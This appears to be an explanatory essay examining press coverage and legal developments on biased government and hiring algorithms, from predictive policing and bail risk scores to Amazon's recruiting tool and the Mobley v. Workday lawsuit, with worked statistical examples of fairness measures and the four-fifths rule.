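Predictive policing has outlasted the product. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies it, told The Markup that large companies would build forecasts into broader police software and were "just not going to call it predictive policing". This makes it hard to count the departments that use it. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, describes predictive policing as one of the most debated strategies in American policing.

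CivicScape and PredPol ranked places, but other systems pick out people. The Chicago police had a list that scored people's risk of involvement in gun violence, and in 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times found that Black men made up 85% of those with the highest scores. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Publishing code would help even less here, since the public learned of these units from reporters.

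### "Extreme vetting"

In November 2017 Gershgorn covered a Department of Homeland Security proposal to use software to screen the social media posts of immigrants and visitors. The software would judge whether a person was a threat and whether they would be a "positively contributing member of society". PredPol could compare its forecasts with later crime reports, but no such check existed for this proposal. Government Executive reprinted the story as *More Than 50 Experts Told DHS That Using AI For 'Extreme Vetting'* (2017).

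The 54 experts who signed the letter objected that nobody had data on who contributes positively, so an algorithm would have to learn from proxies. Income is an obvious proxy, and using it would turn away more poor people. As with emotion recognition, more training data would not help. Gershgorn explained this clearly and noticed that nobody from IBM, which had shown interest in building the software, had signed.

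### How an algorithmic impact assessment would work

An algorithmic impact assessment is a public review of an automated system's likely effects, made before a government agency uses it. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed one for the AI Now Institute, modelled partly on the environmental reviews that US federal agencies must carry out. It would work like this:

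1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system. The definition should be narrow enough to leave out spell-checkers but broad enough to include software that assigns children to schools.
2. It discloses each system it has or wants, including the system's purpose, reach and timetable.
3. It assesses the system for errors, bias and harm to the communities affected, and explains how it will deal with them.
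4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments, and the agency answers before it makes a final decision.
6. If the agency hides a system or does a poor assessment, people can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
7. The agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

The review would also cover donated software. This matters because Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues also expected that researchers often wouldn't need source code if they had the training data or a record of past decisions. PredPol's leaked forecasts support this view, since they revealed much more about who was affected than CivicScape's published code did.

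Gershgorn covered the proposal in April 2018, in a story available at Route Fifty as *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards*. The story summarizes the proposal fairly, but it overstates one point and has one serious omission. Gershgorn wrote that vendors who claim trade secrecy "shouldn't bid for government work", whereas Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to make vendors waive secrecy over information such as tests for accuracy and disparate impact. He also left out the right to challenge an agency in court. Without that right, an agency could publish a poor assessment and carry on.

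The weakest part of the plan is that an agency that wants a system writes the first assessment of it. As an example of how this can fail, Reisman and colleagues cited a federal environmental review in Corpus Christi, Texas, that did not predict that a highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Reisman and colleagues also warned that outside researchers might end up doing the checking unpaid, and suggested funding an independent oversight body.

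Governments have only partly adopted AI Now's proposal for impact assessments. By 2021 Canada required its government agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment for the algorithms they use, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. A checklist is easier to enforce than AI Now's full process, but also easier to complete without thinking. In the US, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, proposed assessments for companies with many users, whereas AI Now had proposed them for public agencies.

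### California's bail law

Gershgorn's most balanced story on government software was *California just replaced cash bail with algorithms*, published by Quartz in 2018. Under cash bail, defendants who can't pay a deposit for their release may stay in jail until trial. That August, Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10, which would replace the deposit with a risk score starting in October 2019.

Each county would rate people as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime. According to EFF, a digital rights group, anyone with a high rating would have to stay in jail at least until arraignment, the hearing where a court reads out the charges. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that such tools take facts like age and number of convictions, then look at how often people with similar profiles missed court or were rearrested.

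One argument for the scores is that cash bail is harmful. Udi Ofer of the ACLU argued in Mother Jones (2018) that people who have not been convicted of anything can spend months in jail because they are poor, and may lose their jobs and homes. Jessica Bartholow, whose anti-poverty group co-sponsored the law, told Gershgorn that fewer people would stay in jail. Scores may also be easier to check for racial differences than a judge's unaided opinion. Judges have to guess at the risk even without a score, and researchers can't rerun a judge on thousands of old cases, as they can a formula if they have the right records.

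Raj Jayadev of the activist group Silicon Valley De-Bug predicted the opposite, that more people would stay in jail. Rashida Richardson of AI Now doubted that the scores could be fair when the data came from biased police and courts. Bartholow shared some of this worry, telling Gershgorn that with a secret tool, "we're surrendering to an algorithm that we can't change or really know".

The law called for a review in 2023 to check for bias, but people disagree about what counts as bias in a risk score. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of those with a high rating and 10% of those with a low rating are later rearrested.

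| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Rated high and rearrested | 360 | 120 |
| Rated high and not rearrested | 240 | 80 |
| Everyone not rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were rated high | 40% | 10% |

The county could say that the tool is fair because each rating means the same thing in both groups. A defendant could answer that people in group A who would not have been rearrested are four times as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in the other group. Both would be right. When one group has a higher rearrest rate and the ratings mean the same for everyone, any tool that wrongly rates some people high will have a gap of this kind. And if police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of its higher rearrest rate comes from the patrols. Someone also has to decide whether it is acceptable to jail 320 people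 who would not have been rearrested, which an algorithm cannot do.

Neither side's prediction was tested. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold, and voters rejected it in November 2020 by 56.4% to 43.6%, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). The result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of algorithms. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25 Preserving Cash Bail in California* reported that most law enforcement groups opposed the law, as did progressives who wanted to end cash bail but feared that the new system would jail more people. The vote left California with both cash bail and risk scores, which many counties were already using, according to VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms*.

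### AI Now's October symposium

In October 2018 Gershgorn reported on AI Now's annual symposium in New York, where speakers argued that algorithms reproduce the problems of the institutions they automate. His Quartz story, *Algorithms can’t fix societal problems—and often amplify them* (2018), includes an example from Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to help screen phone calls about children in danger. The software's developers told Eubanks they could check whether racial bias affected which calls led to an investigation. Eubanks replied that most of the bias came earlier, because people reported Black and biracial families 350% more often than white ones. Screeners could investigate the same share of calls about each group and still investigate far more Black families.

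Sherrilyn Ifill of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund made a similar point about police face recognition. She argued that bias was inevitable if the New York police combined software that was less accurate on darker skin with their gang database, which consists overwhelmingly of people of colour. She wanted the authorities to fix bias in policing before spending tax money on technology.

The headline presents the speakers' argument as fact, and Gershgorn quoted nobody from the county or any other agency. He also relied heavily on AI Now, whose people signed the vetting letter, wrote the impact assessment proposal, criticised the bail law and hosted the symposium. The institute knew the subject well, but because the four stories share it as a source, they are not independent evidence that government software is biased.

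Kevin De Liban, a lawyer, described how he obtained the algorithm that Arkansas used to cut his disabled clients' care and got it invalidated. When he asked his audience what the state would do next, someone shouted, "Another algorithm!" De Liban agreed, and said he hoped the state had learned something.

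## Hiring software and the employer's liability

Applicants rejected by software usually can't test it or read its code, but US law lets them sue the employer. Gershgorn made this point in *Companies are on the hook if their hiring algorithms are biased*, a Quartz article from October 2018 that Nextgov lists under his name. His two main examples were a tool that Amazon had abandoned and a product that favoured applicants named Jared.

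### Amazon's recruiting tool

Reuters broke the Amazon story in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and had them rate applicants from one to five stars. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

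By 2015 the team knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which are harder to correct for than an explicit term like "women's". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that the models wouldn't learn others.

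Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because the software was biased and partly because it recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that were close to random. Goodman wrote that the company dropped the project after a year, which seems to confuse when the bias was discovered with when the work ended.

Gershgorn's summary is accurate except perhaps where he says Amazon used its own "hiring data". Dastin described résumés that people had submitted. Hiring data would show whom Amazon's recruiters chose, so a model could copy their preferences, whereas résumés show only who applied. Dastin doesn't explain what counted as success for the models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the bias came from past recruiters and how much from the shortage of female applicants.

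No one outside Amazon knows whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Reuters had no figures for how many men and women the software recommended, which would be the first evidence a court would want.

### The Jared and lacrosse story

Gershgorn's other example came from Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer. One of his clients was considering a résumé-screening product and wanted to know what criteria it used. An audit found that the software rated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two best predictors of job performance, and the client didn't use the product.

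Gershgorn's article appears to be the first published account of the story, which has since been widely repeated. The labour law blog OnLabor called the tool "notorious", though nobody has identified the product. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), imagined a workplace "filled only with men named Jared". Neither adds a second source. Gershgorn named the lawyer but not the client, the vendor or the product, so nobody can check the audit.

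The result could be due to chance. Suppose software compares 50,000 résumé terms, as many as Amazon's did, with employees' performance ratings, and none of the terms is related to performance. At the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, about 2,500 of them will still appear to predict it. The link may also have been real at that company. If managers gave their best ratings to well-off white men, then the name Jared and lacrosse were proxies for belonging to that group. More data would help weed out chance correlations but would not correct biased ratings.

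The story illustrates well how hiring software can fail and why a buyer should ask how it works. It doesn't show how often such failures happen. Nor does it show that anyone lost a job, since the only customer in the story decided against the software.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An employer can break US discrimination law without meaning to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores, the Supreme Court held that a neutral-looking requirement can be illegal if it shuts out a protected group and isn't justified by the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Suppose 120 people apply for a job through a screening program:

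| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Women | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The women's rate is half the men's (30% ÷ 60% = 0.5). Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of disparate impact. To reach 0.8, the program would have had to pass 20 women instead of 12.

This is only a rule of thumb, and it ignores how many people applied. With the numbers above, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in 1,000 tries. If 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.5, but luck could easily explain the gap. An employer that passed 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women would satisfy the rule with a ratio of 0.83, even though luck could not explain the difference. Courts can look at statistical significance as well as the ratio.

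Once applicants have shown a disparity, the employer must show that the screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A strength test might qualify for a job that involves heavy lifting. A preference for lacrosse players would be hard to defend in an office, even if it predicted good ratings there, and Girouard made a similar point to Gershgorn. If the employer succeeds, applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful method with less disparity.

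An employer that buys hiring software from a vendor is still liable for it, because the employer chose how to select people. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer describing the position of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, as being that the employer "will be liable for mistakes made by third-party vendors". Gershgorn's headline was therefore right about who is responsible for the software, though a company with lopsided results can still win its case.

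### The senators' letters

A month earlier, Gershgorn had reported that seven members of Congress were asking federal agencies about AI bias. His Quartz article *Senators are asking whether artificial intelligence could violate US civil rights laws* describes their letters to the EEOC, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, with replies due by the end of September. Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren asked the EEOC whether the technology could violate the Civil Rights Act, the Equal Pay Act or the Americans with Disabilities Act.

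Those laws already covered hiring software, since they apply to an employer's practices whether or not a computer is involved. The useful question was what an employer would have to prove. The senators asked the EEOC how employers should demonstrate job-relatedness, according to HR Policy Association's *Senate Democrats Demand EEOC Guidelines on Facial Recognition Technologies* (2018), but Gershgorn left this out. His headline also made the letters sound broader than they were, because the senators wanted EEOC guidelines on facial analysis, not résumé screening. He got a comment from Joy Buolamwini, who said agencies would need to improve their "ability to scrutinize AI-enabled systems".

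The EEOC could not have settled the matter by itself. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Anything it told employers about fair algorithms would have been guidance, which courts may follow or ignore.

### Whether tested software is fairer than a recruiter

Vendors reasonably argue that human recruiters are biased too and, like judges, are harder to test than software. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that building a fair system and scaling it up to do the work of 1,000 HR staff is much easier than training 1,000 people to be fair, but that it is also much easier to make the system very discriminatory. A bad model can turn away the same people at every company that uses it, not just at one employer as a prejudiced recruiter would.

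In a 2020 working paper that HR Dive (2020) summarised, researchers built three résumé screeners for first-round interviews and found that one designed for "exploration" could improve both the diversity and the quality of the candidates. An ordinary screener ranks people by its best estimate of how they will do, while an exploring one adds credit when that estimate is uncertain. Suppose it estimates a familiar kind of candidate's chance of success at 50%, give or take 5 points, and an unfamiliar kind's at 45%, give or take 20. It compares the upper ends (55% and 65%) and selects the second candidate for an interview. It then learns whether its low estimate was right, which it couldn't do if it always picked the familiar candidate.

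The performance of a well-designed screener doesn't show how the products vendors sell perform. Raghavan and colleagues, at Cornell and Microsoft, reviewed the public material of companies that sell automated hiring assessments (19 companies, according to Fortune, 2019). They concluded that the software may optimize for oversimplified goals and so perpetuate bias. They could study only what the vendors chose to publish, which limits the finding, but the vendors can fairly be criticized for not disclosing more. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, had already called for independent audits and new EEOC rules.

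Some vendors have since paid for audits. HireVue, which assesses video interviews, hired a firm that found no bias, but the audit didn't cover its most controversial features, facial analysis and predictions of job performance, according to Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*. Another vendor, pymetrics, let university researchers check whether its screening met the four-fifths rule. It did, by the company's own methods. But pymetrics funded the audit and its staff helped write the resulting paper, and nobody examined combinations of race and sex, as *Gender Shades* had done for faces. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

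| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.83, as is the ratio of Black to white applicants' rates. Both ratios satisfy the rule, yet Black women pass only two-thirds as often as every other group. Pooling different jobs or employers can hide a gap in the same way. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

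The four-fifths rule also doesn't measure how well the software chooses applicants, since tossing a coin for each one would satisfy the rule, given enough applicants.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these ideas is a lawsuit against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying. A hundred rejections prove little by themselves, because someone with a 2% chance at each job would be rejected 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. Evidence from many applicants would be much stronger. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40, who may number in the millions,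 according to Law and the Workplace (2025).

Mobley's lawyers argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them, not that it was his employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed. If it succeeds, vendors could be liable alongside their customers, which goes further than Gershgorn's headline.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed with that argument, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In the same order, she dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected those conditions. Bussing predicted in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that such a claim would work "with different facts".

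In June, Judge Lin allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

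None of this shows that Workday's software is biased, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks only whether the law would give them a case. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Ignoring protected traits is a weak defence against disparate impact, since a criterion such as an employment gap is not a protected trait but can still disadvantage a protected group. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the test results would be much stronger evidence than that assurance.

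### Enforcement in 2026

While Mobley's case moved forward, the federal government stopped bringing cases like it. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes an April 2025 executive order that aimed to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. That September, the EEOC told its staff in an internal memo to close nearly all pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers received letters allowing them to sue within 90 days.

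The order did not change Title VII, so private suits remain possible. But people who can't afford a lawyer lose an agency that could investigate for them, though it had not done much about AI. Seyfarth Shaw found that before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Rubin (2026), in *Hidden in Code*, counts the EEOC's case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup as an example of AI bias. That software rejected all women aged 55 and over and all men aged 60 and over, so nobody needed statistics to find the discrimination.

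The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Employers might welcome this less than they expect, because they would still face private suits but would no longer have the EEOC's established instructions for showing that a test is job-related.

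Some states have done the opposite. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and from using postcodes as a proxy for race. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the data for four years, which would help an applicant who needs pass rates for a lawsuit.

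New York City tried audits first. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The notice matters because, as Goodman told Reuters in 2018, candidates might never know that an employer had used such a tool. The audit divides the selection rate of each group, including combinations of race and sex, by that of the most successful group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so may give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The law applies only if the software substantially replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether it does.
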